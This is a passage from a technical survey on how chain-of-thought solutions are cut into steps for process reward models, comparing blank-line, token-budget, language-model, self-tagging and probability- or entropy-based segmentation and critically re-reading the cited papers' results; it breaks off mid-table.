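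Splitting a string is practical because it requires no model call, always produces the same steps from the same text, and leaves the policy model's wording unchanged.

Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, also argue that the human labels in PRM800K suggest paragraph boundaries often match the points where a person would see a new subgoal. This argument seems weak because the annotators judged the steps they received, and their labels don't record whether a step began and ended in a sensible place. The boundaries were also single line breaks from a model that had learned to write them, so they are poor evidence about blank lines in other models' text.

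### Where these rules fail

Like the lead-ins in the pens solution, a step such as "Let's call the numerator x." is too small to judge. In long reasoning traces, the number of such steps also becomes a problem. *Beyond the First Error* (2025), a PRM study, argues against cutting at blank lines because it breaks up the meaning and produces many steps, which require more annotation.

Splitting at blank lines can also break up text that belongs together. Wang and colleagues give code snippets, multi-line algebraic derivations and simple enumerations of cases as examples. In a proof by cases, every listed case may be correct while another is missing. If each case is its own step, the omission doesn't belong to any step. Blank lines also tend to separate equations from their explanations.

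The opposite failure occurs when a long paragraph contains several ideas, so that one label covers both true and false claims, as in line 5 of the pens solution.

These step boundaries depend on the policy model's formatting habits, so switching to another policy model can change the steps even if the splitting script stays the same. Scores for the two models' outputs then apply to pieces of different sizes, even if the PRM is the same.

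The most detailed measurements of these effects come from studies that use the same segmentation but don't train a PRM. Wei and colleagues study how parts of a chain of thought influence one another, and Wang and colleagues use language models as judges. *PACR* is closer to a PRM because it rewards each step in reinforcement learning for raising the policy model's confidence in the correct answer. Sullivan and Koller's definition would count it as a fixed, untrained PRM.

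### A prompt that did not match the rule

The clearest case of dependence on formatting is *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, September 2026), a preregistered reproduction of a method that Zhao proposed earlier that year for telling reliable chains of thought from unreliable ones. At each step boundary, a script samples five short continuations and computes the entropy of their final answers, which is zero when all five agree and grows as the answers vary more. A chain counts as monotone if the entropy never rises by more than 0.01 from one boundary to the next. The study doesn't involve a PRM, but rollout labels also come from sampling at every boundary, so poorly placed boundaries could damage the labels and the entropy measurements in similar ways.

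Cochran ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and on MATH-500, a subset of 500 problems from MATH. Zhao's script looked for numbered steps and fell back on blank lines or sentences. Cochran's cut at blank lines, with at most eight steps per chain, and excluded any chain with fewer than two steps that yielded an answer. The share of excluded chains varied widely:

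| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 14.0% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The cause was that the prompt required each reasoning step to be "on its own line", while the script needed a blank line between steps. Mistral followed the instruction literally, so the script often treated its whole solution as one step. Cochran reran 100 of Mistral's GSM8K problems and kept the full text. The rule excluded 14 of the resulting chains. Thirteen of these had fewer than two blocks when split at blank lines, but all 14 had at least two steps when split at single line breaks.

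The choice of rule also changed the typical number of steps per chain. In the reruns, Mistral's median chain had 2 steps under the blank-line rule and 8 under the line-break rule. For Qwen on MATH-500, the medians were 7 and 25. Checking only for failed cuts would not have revealed this difference, because the blank-line rule had excluded almost none of Qwen's chains.

Coarser steps also make a chain more likely to pass this test, because there are fewer places where the entropy can rise. If entropy has a 10% chance of rising between each boundary and the next, 81% of chains with two such intervals count as monotone, but only 43% of chains with eight. On GSM8K, 69.3% of Mistral's chains and 56.3% of Qwen's were monotone. Cochran attributes part of that gap to Mistral's shorter sequences and warns against comparing the two figures.

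Cochran capped the number of steps to limit computation, since a chain of 40 steps would need about 205 continuations. But with the cap, the last step of a chain with at least eight blocks could contain any amount of leftover reasoning. Between 46% and 56% of Qwen's MATH-500 chains had that many blocks, depending on the chain's token limit.

Cochran reproduced Zhao's main finding. Qwen's monotone chains were more accurate than its other chains by 9.6 percentage points on GSM8K and 27.5 on MATH-500, compared with 11.5 and 33.3 in Zhao's study. Zhao had also reported that the total fall in entropy is unrelated to correctness, but Cochran found this only on GSM8K, where the rank correlation was −0.02. On MATH-500 it was 0.41. The two studies also differ in sampling temperature and other ways, so none of the differences in their results can be attributed to segmentation alone. Cochran had planned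 to isolate the effect of segmentation by comparing line breaks, sentences and 40-token windows on the same chains, but did not run that analysis.

### Fixed token budgets

Counting tokens removes most of the dependence on layout. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use this rule in reinforcement learning to shorten a model's reasoning. Their script works as follows:

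1. Take the reasoning and leave out the final answer.
2. Group the text into steps of about 350 tokens.
3. If this would give more than 25 steps, make the steps longer until it doesn't.
4. Move each boundary forward to the next line break.

A 7,000-token response is split into about 20 steps. A 12,000-token response, the training maximum, is split into 25 steps of about 480 tokens. They prefer this method to splitting at sentence boundaries or transition words such as "wait" because it is simple and robust, and they say that moving the cuts to line breaks makes the pieces cleaner. Capping the number of steps also limits computation, since their method has to evaluate the correct answer once at every boundary.

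They don't train a PRM. They reward each step based on how much it raises the policy model's log-probability of the correct answer. If a response is longer than a target length, they also divide a penalty among its steps. A step that raises the log-probability by g gets a share proportional to e^(−g/τ), where τ is a constant, so more useful steps lose less reward.

How the penalty is shared depends on how the response is cut into steps. Suppose a response consists of two passages of equal length, one with a gain of 1 and the other with no gain, and τ is 1. If each passage is one step, the useful passage receives 27% of the penalty. If each passage is cut into four steps, the useful passage receives 44% when its gain is spread evenly over its steps and 46% when the whole gain falls in one of them. Finer cutting therefore splits the penalty more evenly between the passages and removes much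 of the protection for useful reasoning.

Li and colleagues trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters with four different rules:

| Rule | MATH-500 accuracy | Mean tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line break | 84.4% | 1,450 | 22.5% | 4,307 |
| Sentence | 79.3% | 1,319 | 21.3% | 4,128 |
| Transition word | 85.7% | 1,788 | 23.3% | 5,306 |
| Token budget | 86.5% | 1,597 | 23.3% | 4,627 |

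Before this training, the model scored 83.4% on MATH-500 and 23.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. Cutting at sentence ends lowered both scores, which is consistent with the arithmetic above. The evidence that token budgets work better than line breaks is weaker. The difference on AIME 2025 is less than one problem, and Li and colleagues could tune the step size of the token rule, choosing 350 tokens after trying several sizes on the same benchmarks. With 150 tokens per step, accuracy on MATH-500 was 83.6%, lower than with line breaks.

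Steps can also be too long. On AIME 2024, increasing the step length from 350 to 650 tokens lowered accuracy from 34.0% to 29.0% and lengthened the average response from 4,915 to 7,658 tokens. Steps of 450 tokens worked best on AIME 2025, so the best length varied even within competition mathematics.

Wei and colleagues limit the number of steps but not their length. They cut at blank lines and, if this gives more than 100 steps, merge neighbouring steps until 100 remain. A chain of 140 steps becomes 60 single steps and 40 pairs. The limit keeps the computation manageable, but it also makes steps in the same chain differ in size for reasons unrelated to the content.

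### The defence of simple rules

One defence of these cutting rules is that the exact cut may not matter much. Gwak and colleagues split reasoning traces at blank lines and measured the policy model's average uncertainty about the next token in each step. Among five traces for the same problem, the better choice tended to be one with few sudden jumps in uncertainty between neighbouring steps, or one with high variance in uncertainty across the whole trace. To test whether these findings depended on the cut, they repeated the selection with 2,048-token windows and with cuts at transition words, using three models and three competitions of 30 problems each. They concluded that the patterns were robust.

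Their numbers support a weaker conclusion. With fixed windows, choosing traces for high variance beat choosing for low variance in eight of the nine combinations of model and competition, but choosing for few jumps and choosing for many gave identical accuracy in all nine. This is expected, because a jump counts only if it lies more than three standard deviations from the average change, and among m numbers none can lie more than √(m − 1) standard deviations from their mean. A trace therefore needs at least 11 changes, which takes 12 windows, or more than 22,000 tokens, before any jump can count. Shorter traces all have a count of zero, so the count can't distinguish between them.

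Cutting at transition words reversed the pattern. Choosing for few jumps won in seven of the nine combinations, while choosing for high variance won in four, tied in two and lost in three. Each alternative cut preserved one finding and erased or weakened the other. Anyone who uses blank-line cutting for a new measurement would do well to check each result under another rule.

Wang and colleagues favour simple rules over asking a language model to mark the steps. They argue that the model's boundaries change from one run to the next and that it may alter the text while copying it. They would prefer a specialised segmentation model, but without one they modify the blank-line rule to cut only at blank lines that follow a full stop, exclamation mark or question mark. A sentence that ends in a colon then stays with the equation below it, and most code stays in one piece because its lines rarely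 end in such a mark. The change can only remove boundaries, so it doesn't help split the output of a model like Mistral that leaves no blank lines.

How well the repaired rule works is still unknown, because Wang and colleagues measured their judges' accuracy on two collections of solutions that were already split into steps. They kept those splits to make their results comparable with the human labels.

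## Cutting by meaning with a language model

A language model can read a solution and mark where one thought ends and the next begins. This should avoid the fragments and overloaded paragraphs that formatting rules produce, but it takes more compute and can fail in new ways. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method in full and compares it with cutting at blank lines.

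### Three rules for a step

Xiong and colleagues, most of them at Meta, call their steps chunks. They wrote three rules for where a chunk begins and ends:

- A chunk serves one clear purpose, such as setting up an equation, carrying out a self-contained calculation or stating a conclusion.
- Its lines form a continuous flow of reasoning.
- A new chunk begins when the work enters a new phase, for example when the solution turns from solving for a variable to checking the answer, or inserts an explanatory side note.

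These rules would probably divide the pens solution by ideas, into three steps.

Their main example comes from a solution about complex numbers by a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model tends to leave a blank line before and after each equation, so cutting at blank lines produces this run of steps:

1. "Similarly, for the second term, we have:"
2. An equation that replaces z with x + yi in the second term.
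3. A sentence that expands z² + 4i − 3 and ends with "we get:"
4. An equation that simplifies z − i + 2.
5. "Using the same logic as above, the magnitude is:"

The formula for the magnitude then follows on its own. Pieces 1 and 5 contain almost nothing to judge, and the equations are separated from the words that explain them. Cutting by meaning turns the whole passage into one step that simplifies the second term.

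The same passage shows that a larger step can hide a mistake. The expansion in piece 3 is correct, but in piece 4 the model writes z − i + 2 as (x + 2) + yi when it should be (x + 2) + (y − 1)i. Cutting at blank lines puts this mistake in its own step, while merging the pieces gives it the same label as the correct expansion.

The language model also applies the rules loosely. In another example, the last chunk contains a restatement of two equations, a digression into the law of cosines with a remark that the problem doesn't need it, and then the sum of the answer's digits. Under the third rule, the digression should have started a new chunk.

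### Teaching the policy model to mark its own steps

Xiong and colleagues used a large model only to prepare training examples. The policy model then learned to mark the steps itself:

1. The policy model writes 16 solutions to each of 20,000 problems from NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of mathematics problems.
2. A script keeps up to four correct solutions per problem.
3. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, puts tags around the chunks of each solution. It does this eight times per solution.
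4. A script discards every output that breaks the format or fails to reproduce the original text exactly.
5. Fine-tuning on the remaining outputs teaches the policy model to write the tags as it solves a problem.

The check in the fourth stage guards against changes to the text but doesn't test whether the boundaries are sensible. If several of the eight outputs pass, the training data can include the same solution divided into steps in different ways. All the examples come from correct solutions, but a PRM also needs good boundaries in incorrect ones.

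The fine-tuned models wrote fewer, longer steps and solved about as many problems as before:

| Model | Division | Steps per solution | Tokens per solution | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Blank lines | 9.6 | 687 | 44.2% |
| 1.5B | Own tags | 6.0 | 714 | 44.7% |
| 7B | Blank lines | 9.9 | 733 | 73.3% |
| 7B | Own tags | 6.8 | 768 | 73.3% |

The smaller model's average step increased from about 72 tokens to 119. Its solutions grew by about five tokens per step, which the tags alone might explain.

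A policy model that marks its own steps needs no separate segmenter at test time, and a search can pause at each closing tag. As with numbered steps, however, a PRM that scores another model's text still needs some other way to divide it.

### Labels, costs and the judge

To label the steps, Xiong and colleagues had the fine-tuned policy model write 16 solutions to each problem and kept 40,000 problems that had both correct and incorrect solutions. They then sampled 16 rollouts from the end of each intermediate step. With the 7B model, this took about 14 days on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. For the 1.5B model, cutting at the model's own tags instead of at blank lines reduced the number of labelled steps from 5.46 million to 3.46 million. At 16 rollouts per step, that lowered the total from about 87 million rollouts to about 55 million.

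They tried three kinds of rollout label: Math-Shepherd's any-success rule, Setlur and colleagues' combination of value and change in value, and a ratio rule. The ratio rule marks a step as good if the value after it, divided by the value before it, exceeds 0.8 for the smaller model or 0.7 for the larger.

The PRM here reads the problem, the earlier steps and the new step, then writes an analysis of the new step that ends with "Positive" or "Negative". Xiong and colleagues trained it with GRPO, sampling four analyses per step and giving a reward of 1 to each verdict that matched the rollout label. They prompted it to check whether the step contains an explicit error, but the reward depends on how the rollouts turned out. A PRM that correctly identifies an error therefore gets no reward if the rollouts often recover from it.

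The balance between positive and negative labels had a large effect on the judge's performance. With the 1.5B model, 70.2% of the steps were positive under the any-success rule and 56.5% under the ratio rule. A judge can do well on such data by approving nearly every step, so Xiong and colleagues discarded examples from the larger class until the two classes were equal. When they skipped this for the 7B judge with the ratio rule, its average on ProcessBench fell from 60.5 to 47.9.

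The best 7B judge averaged 61.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 39.7 for a supervised judge that was trained on the same labels and answered with a single token. Training the 7B judge by reinforcement learning took another five days on eight processors.

The judge also guided search. It either accepted each step or had the policy model write a new one, up to five times. With the ratio rule, this raised average accuracy on two sets of problems from 31.2% to 36.9% for the 1.5B model and from 57.4% to 63.3% for the 7B model. With the smaller model, the search discarded 885 tokens per problem and kept 596. Rejecting a larger step wastes more tokens, because any correct work in it is discarded too.

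### Self-marked steps against blank lines

To test the segmentation itself, Xiong and colleagues trained 1.5B judges on both kinds of steps. The scores are averages over the four groups of problems in ProcessBench:

| Label rule | Training | Blank lines | Own tags | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rollout succeeds | Supervised | 27.5 | 27.2 | −0.3 |
| Any rollout succeeds | Reinforcement learning | 32.4 | 36.1 | +3.7 |
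| Ratio of values | Supervised | 23.9 | 24.1 | +0.2 |
| Ratio of values | Reinforcement learning | 31.0 | 36.2 | +5.2 |

With reinforcement learning, the self-marked steps gave higher scores on all four groups of problems under both label rules. The gains were largest on the two hardest groups, at 4.8 to 9.0 points. The averages for supervised training combine gains and losses. Under the any-success rule, self-marked steps raised the score on GSM8K problems by 5.6 points and lowered it on MATH problems by 5.0.

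Xiong and colleagues suggest that self-segmentation filters out noisy and uninformative steps, and that reinforcement learning is more sensitive to data quality than supervised training. The first suggestion fits how rollout labels are calculated. If a lead-in leaves the value unchanged at 0.5, the ratio rule with 16 rollouts on each side and a threshold of 0.8 will mark it as bad about 28% of the time by chance. Joining the lead-in to its equation removes that label. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the any-success rule almost never rejects a step with a value of 0.5, and judges trained with that rule also gained 3.7 points.

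The claim about reinforcement learning is harder to assess because the judges trained that way also write an analysis before judging, and the supervised ones don't. A step like "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" gives a judge little to analyze, so larger steps may help the written analysis rather than the training algorithm. Xiong and colleagues trained a judge by reinforcement learning without the analysis, and it scored 34.3 with self-marked steps. Training the same judge on blank-line steps would help separate the two explanations.

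Cutting at blank lines produced 58% more labelled steps than cutting by meaning, so a supervised judge trained on all of them saw more examples, each with a shorter step. Cutting by meaning could therefore be more useful per example, even though the supervised scores were equal. The difference in the number of examples probably matters less in reinforcement learning. The run reported for the 7B judge had 800 updates with 1,024 examples each, or about 820,000 examples, far fewer than either method produced.

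Another difference is the fine-tuning on tagged solutions, which taught the policy model to write tags but also gave it extra training on correct solutions. Xiong and colleagues normally start the judge from the same model as the policy, so the extra training may have affected the judge too. A cleaner test would cut the same solutions by both methods and start both judges from the same model.

Chance could also affect the results, since Xiong and colleagues report only one score per setting. A rough calculation puts the error from the choice of test solutions at about one point for each average, but this doesn't include variation from retraining the judge. For their supervised 7B judges, the paper gives two sets of averages under the same descriptions, and these differ by one to three points. If those are separate runs, a gain of 3.7 points from a single pair of runs is suggestive but not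 conclusive. The paper also attributes the score of 32.4 to the any-success rule in one place and to the ratio rule in another, though swapping the two blank-line scores would still leave gains of 3.8 and 5.1 points.

Every judge scored the benchmark's own fixed steps, so the comparison measures whether training on larger steps carries over to steps cut by someone else. ProcessBench solutions average 7.1 steps, which is closer to the 6.0 of the self-marked solutions than to the 9.6 from splitting at blank lines. The problems differ, so these averages aren't strictly comparable, but some of the gain could come from training on steps closer in size to the benchmark's.

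The results support larger, self-contained steps for a judge that writes out its reasoning, at least at 1.5 billion parameters. The method needed 37% fewer labels, and no average fell by more than 0.3 points. Needing fewer labels is a good reason to use it even if repeat experiments find smaller gains in accuracy.

### Can a language model copy and cut reliably?

In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang and colleagues objected that language-model segmenters alter the text and give different boundaries each time. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps the structure of reasoning traces, supports the first objection. It reports that models asked to divide a whole trace often returned pieces that didn't match the original, and that some pieces were longer than 10,000 characters. *ReasoningFlow* therefore used a script to find the paragraphs first, keeping blocks of equations together, and had a language model divide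 only those paragraphs.

Another approach is to state the requirement in the prompt. In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) tell GPT-5.4 to cut a string into pieces that join up to the exact original. The prompt forbids gaps, overlaps and corrections. It also requires the model to keep filler and repetition, continue past the first final answer, and end the last piece mid-sentence if the text breaks off there. A script can check all of this, as Xiong and colleagues did with Llama's output. The method still takes a lot of compute because the segmenter has to write out the full text again, and the solutions averaged more than 11,000 tokens on AIME 2025.

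The same prompt tells GPT-5.4 to use its own judgement about where a step ends. Pardinas and colleagues used the resulting steps to study how reinforcement learning had changed their model, not to train a PRM. They found about as many steps per solution as before, with roughly 35% fewer tokens per step in correct solutions, and concluded that their model had learned to express each step more concisely. That conclusion depends on GPT-5.4 applying the same standard for what a step is. If GPT-5.4 tends to divide any text into a similar number of pieces, shorter solutions will automatically have shorter steps.

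The evidence on stability is more favourable. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, study how models reason about harmful requests. They had three experts divide 200 reasoning traces and took the experts' consensus as the reference. Boundary F1 combines the share of a segmenter's boundaries that match the reference with the share of reference boundaries it finds:

| Segmenter | Boundary F1 | Cohen's κ with humans |
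|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentence boundaries | 0.412 | 0.231 |
| BERT, sequence labelling | 0.456 | 0.269 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.885 | 0.768 |
| GPT-4o | 0.912 | 0.845 |

BERT is an older and much smaller kind of language model. Gao and colleagues don't report repeated runs of the same segmenter, but their figures put a rough limit on how far two runs can differ. If each run places as many boundaries as the experts and matches 91.2% of the experts' boundaries, any two runs share at least 82% of their boundaries, which is less stable than a script but far from arbitrary.

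Mathematics may be harder to divide this way because a long derivation has fewer visible changes of subject than the text divided in *SafeRBench*. There, each piece also gets one of six labels for its purpose, such as guessing what the user wants or warning that a request is illegal, and the prompt discourages runs of small pieces with the same label. Many boundaries therefore fall where the subject visibly changes.

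A script can sometimes imitate a language model's boundaries. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes one that looks for transition words and keeps very short pieces attached to their neighbours. On 545 answers to graduate-level science questions, 91.5% of its pieces matched GPT-5 Mini's division, and nearly all the rest were too large. GPT-5 Mini had helped to choose the transition words, so the agreement isn't fully independent. The word list is specific to each policy model, so the script depends on the model's writing habits, as cutting at blank lines does.

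Splitting at blank lines may also work better than is often assumed. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) labels the kinds of thinking in the output of reasoning models and finds that 82.2% of paragraphs contain exactly one kind. In a subset of 100 texts, splitting into sentences instead raised the share from 73.2% to 89.0% but produced 1.63 times as many pieces to label. This is some evidence that paragraphs mixing several ideas are not a major problem. However, the measure doesn't detect fragments, because a lead-in cut off from its equation also contains only one kind of thinking and so counts as a success.

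### Merging small steps

If the main problem is that steps are too fragmented, a simpler fix is to merge neighbouring steps regardless of meaning. Hu, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning* because many steps only repeat earlier ones. They merge every C consecutive steps, give each group the label of its last step, and repeat with smaller values of C down to 1. The PRM trains on the largest groups first and single steps last. Once trained, it scores single steps.

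They trained PRMs on PRM800K with two Qwen models and three loss functions, and used them to choose among 8 to 64 solutions. Adding pairs of steps raised average accuracy over five runs in all 12 comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.4 points. With larger groups (C = 4) and a loss that ranks the steps of a solution against each other, the PRM did no better than one trained without merging on one set of problems, and did worse on MATH-500.

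It isn't obvious why the pairs help. A pair made of steps 1 and 2 has the same prefix and label as step 2, so it adds no new judgement of the solution. It does change the weight of the label at step 2, the order of training and perhaps the separators in the PRM's input. A comparison run that repeated every second label without merging steps would show whether the merging itself matters.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also train on single steps and pairs. They hope their Hierarchical Reward Model will recognise when a later step repairs an earlier mistake, and that using pairs will make doubtful step boundaries matter less. Their four labelling rules amount to giving each pair the label of its second step, with PRM800K's neutral label counted as negative. A correct calculation followed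 by a lead-in can therefore become a negative pair. They don't use longer groups because those allow too many combinations of labels, though the last-step rule of Hu and colleagues works at any length.

In the first experiment, a reward model chose each next step from N candidates written by a 72B Qwen model. As N rose from 2 to 24, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 57.7% with an ordinary PRM but rose from 72.2% to 80.0% with the hierarchical model. These figures are all multiples of 1/90, which suggests that the test had only 90 problems, but the final gap of 20 problems is still large. The second experiment used automatic labels and a 7B policy model. With 512 candidates per step, the hierarchical model raised accuracy from 68.8% to 73.6% on MATH-500 and from 91.8% to 92.6% on GSM8K. Some of this gain may come from extra training, since the hierarchical model trained on about 30% more examples,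 for 120 processor-hours instead of 84.

The second experiment also shows the risk of prompting a model to mark its steps without fine-tuning it to do so. In the first experiment, a step ended at the end of a formula, but in the second, each step had to start with a numbered heading. With an ordinary PRM and two candidates, the 72B model scored 70.0% in the first experiment and 23.3% in the second. The reward models were also trained on different data, but Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores to the six-step limit and to answers that their script couldn't extract because the model had strayed from the format. The models that Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned to write tags lost no accuracy.

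Both methods use the larger steps only to train the PRM, which still scores one small step at a time after training.

### Finding boundaries with a PRM

A PRM's own scores can also suggest where to cut, because they can point to large changes in value without new rollouts. Text Technology Lab's *RTPRMBase*, part of the RT-SEG software for dividing reasoning traces, works roughly like this:

1. A script cuts the text into sentences or clauses.
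2. A Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K scores each of them.
3. At each position, the program compares the average of the four scores before it with the average of the four scores from there on.
4. It places a boundary wherever the difference, up or down, exceeds a threshold.

By default, the threshold is the 60th percentile of the differences in that text, with an adjustment near the beginning. About 40% of positions in any long text will therefore exceed it, even if the scores hardly change, so the number of boundaries depends mostly on the percentile setting. The scores determine where the boundaries go.

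The method depends on an earlier segmentation, because the PRM can't score anything until the script has cut the text into sentences. This does little harm if the goal is only to divide a finished text for analysis, but it becomes circular if the new boundaries are used to train another PRM. For example, if the first PRM scores "96 − 15 = 91" as highly as the correct lines around it, the method groups them all into one step, and the next PRM is trained on that step. New labels from people or rollouts could still show that the step contains a mistake, but not which line it is in. If the first PRM also supplies the labels, the mistake enters the training data labeled as correct.

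## Cutting by the model's own probabilities

None of the rules so far would put a boundary inside "96 − 15 = 91", although that is where the pens solution goes wrong. The policy model's token probabilities could be used to find such places. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a script can record these numbers with almost no extra computation. Where no single token has a high probability, the solution could easily have continued differently.

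### AdaptiveStep

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveStep*, use this signal to cut solutions for training a PRM. Their method, which Liu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, works as follows:

1. The policy model writes 30 solutions to each training problem, and a script removes duplicates.
2. For every token in these solutions, the script records the probability that the policy model gave it.
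3. The script pools the probabilities and sets a threshold so that about 2% of all tokens fall below it.
4. Each token below the threshold ends a step, and so does the end of the solution.
5. The policy model runs eight rollouts from each boundary, and the script labels the step by Math-Shepherd's any-success rule.
6. The PRM trains on these labels with the usual cross-entropy loss.

The main mathematics dataset has 388,000 solutions containing 78 million tokens, and about 1.5 million of those tokens fall below the threshold. On average, a solution has about four uncertain tokens and a step is about 40 tokens long. Running eight rollouts at each uncertain token requires about 12 million rollouts.

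In the pens solution, suppose the policy model gave "81" a probability of 0.9 and "91" a probability of 0.05. If the threshold is between these values, the faulty solution gets a boundary right after "91", while a correct solution with "81" in the same place gets none. Liu and colleagues first describe an uncertain token as a possible start of a new step, but their formal definition makes it the last token of the previous step. The formal definition is the useful one here because the prefix ending at "96 − 15 =" can still easily lead to $162, while the prefix that includes "91" usually can't.

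### Results in mathematics

Liu and colleagues trained two PRMs on the same data, one from Llama-3.1-8B and one from Mistral-7B, and tested them in best-of-N and in token-level guided decoding. In guided decoding, the policy model normally writes its most probable token. When that token's probability is below the threshold, the PRM scores several of the most probable tokens, each as a continuation of the text so far, and the highest-scoring one is added to the solution.

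The policy models were Mistral and Llama models fine-tuned on MetaMathQA, a mathematics dataset. The table shows their percent accuracy alone and with each PRM. ER-PRM is the released version of the entropy-regularized PRM.

| Problems | Policy model | Alone | Math-Shepherd | ER-PRM | AdaptiveStep (Llama) | AdaptiveStep (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mistral | 77.10 | 75.66 | 75.13 | 79.53 | 77.33 |
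| GSM8K | Llama | 81.80 | 81.73 | 81.58 | 83.47 | 82.56 |
| MATH-500 | Mistral | 25.00 | 27.60 | 27.80 | 28.60 | 26.80 |
| MATH-500 | Llama | 38.80 | 41.00 | 38.60 | 42.00 | 41.20 |

The largest gain over a policy model working alone is on MATH-500, where accuracy rises from 25.0% to 28.6%. This is a gain of 3.6 percentage points, or 18 of 500 problems. The paper's introduction gives it as 14.4%, which is the relative increase.

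The gain over the other PRMs is smaller and depends on the underlying model. ER-PRM is based on Llama and Math-Shepherd on Mistral, so each can be compared with the AdaptiveStep PRM based on the same model. On MATH-500, the Mistral policy model solved four more problems with the Llama version of AdaptiveStep than with ER-PRM, but four fewer with the Mistral version than with Math-Shepherd. In best-of-64 on GSM8K, the Llama version also beat ER-PRM, 90.45% to 88.70%, and the Mistral version again trailed Math-Shepherd, 85.82% to 86.50%.

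Even the clearer gains can't be credited to segmentation alone, because the baselines were released PRMs with different training solutions and labelling budgets. Math-Shepherd used several models to write and complete solutions, and ER-PRM used 16 rollouts per step. Some of the differences favoured the baselines. Both had trained on MATH test questions outside MATH-500, and Liu and colleagues report that their own data cost less than 70% as much as either baseline's. A controlled test would keep the solutions, the completer and the total number of rollouts fixed and change only the boundaries.

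Guided decoding also favours AdaptiveStep because it requires scores at uncertain tokens in the middle of lines, where the AdaptiveStep PRMs learned to give them. The baselines learned to score complete steps, so their poor results on GSM8K may reflect unfamiliar scoring positions more than poor scoring ability. Liu and colleagues ran a separate test of scoring at other positions.

### Where the uncertain tokens fall

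To see what their method treats as a decision, Liu and colleagues classified the tokens in the solutions of both policy models:

| Kind of token | Mistral: all tokens | Mistral: uncertain tokens | Llama: all tokens | Llama: uncertain tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line break | 3.85% | 2.70% | 2.47% | 6.69% |
| Punctuation | 26.92% | 4.61% | 28.40% | 14.91% |
| Mathematical formula | 3.85% | 21.03% | 3.70% | 20.24% |
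| Symbolic reasoning | 15.39% | 6.79% | 16.05% | 5.66% |
| Conjunction | 20.51% | 29.00% | 20.99% | 23.48% |

In the Mistral solutions, only 2.7% of the uncertain tokens are line breaks, while 21% are inside mathematical expressions, which contain 3.85% of all tokens. The method also found many uncertain tokens in code, mostly in comments. These figures support the criticism that splitting at line breaks misses the places where a solution could continue in different ways.

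The figure for mathematical expressions covers a narrow category, though. The example of a formula is an equation with an unknown, "x + 4x - 10 = 25". Arithmetic in running text, such as "3 + 3 = 6", seems to count as symbolic reasoning, where uncertain tokens are rarer than average. A line like "96 − 15 = 91" could belong to either category. Together, the two categories hold 19% of the tokens and 28% of the uncertain ones, a much weaker concentration than for mathematical expressions alone.

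The result for line breaks doesn't carry over to the second model. In the Mistral solutions, about 1.4% of line breaks fall below the threshold, which is less than the average for all tokens. In the Llama solutions, the figure is about 4.7%, well above average. The token shares seem to be based on counts rounded to whole millions, but the rounding is far too small to explain the difference. A probability rule therefore depends on the policy model, as formatting rules do. Even if two policy models wrote the same text, the rule could place the boundaries differently.

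### The choice of 2%

Liu and colleagues take the 2% from Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which they say reports that deep thinking makes up 2% of human thought. Even if that figure is right for people, it has no clear connection to how many places in a solution a PRM should score. That number surely depends on the policy model, the difficulty of the problems and the budget for rollouts. The paper doesn't compare 2% with other percentages, so its results can't show whether 1% or 5% would have worked better.

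Cutting at a fixed percentage of tokens also sets the number of boundaries in advance, and therefore the average step length. If a policy model becomes more confident everywhere, the threshold moves up and the script still cuts at 2% of the tokens. At that rate, a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens would have about 200 boundaries and need about 1,600 rollouts.

### Entropy instead of probability

AdaptiveStep looks at the probability of the token that the policy model wrote. Most related methods use the entropy of all the possible next tokens instead:

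H = −∑ᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ

where pᵥ is the probability of token v. Like the entropy of final answers that Cochran measured, it grows as the probability spreads out.

The two measures can lead to different cuts. Suppose a policy model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and writes the second. The written token has a low probability, but the entropy is only 0.33. At another position, four tokens have a probability of 0.25 each, so the entropy is 1.39. A rule that cuts when the written token's probability is below 0.2 would cut only at the first position, and a rule that cuts when the entropy is above 1.0 would cut only at the second. The probability rule finds unlikely tokens, which may well be mistakes, while the entropy rule finds positions where the policy model is uncertain, whichever token it then writes.

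Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More Bang for the Buck*, use entropy to train a PRM called EDU-PRM. Their script places a boundary wherever entropy exceeds 1.0, ignoring symbols such as opening brackets. At each boundary, the solution splits into two branches, one for each of the two most probable tokens. Between boundaries, the policy model always writes its most probable token. This produces a binary tree of solutions, and each piece gets its label from the final answers of the branches that pass through it. The boundaries therefore determine which solutions are generated as well as how they are divided.

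The evidence for EDU-PRM is better controlled than the evidence for AdaptiveStep, because Cao and colleagues trained their own versions of Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM on the same data and base models as EDU-PRM. The table shows how often each 72-billion-parameter PRM correctly classified a ProcessBench solution as right or wrong. It includes a variant of EDU-PRM that keeps the boundary rule but samples tokens at random between boundaries.

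| PRM | GSM8K | MATH | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, retrained | 74.5% | 77.8% | 71.0% |
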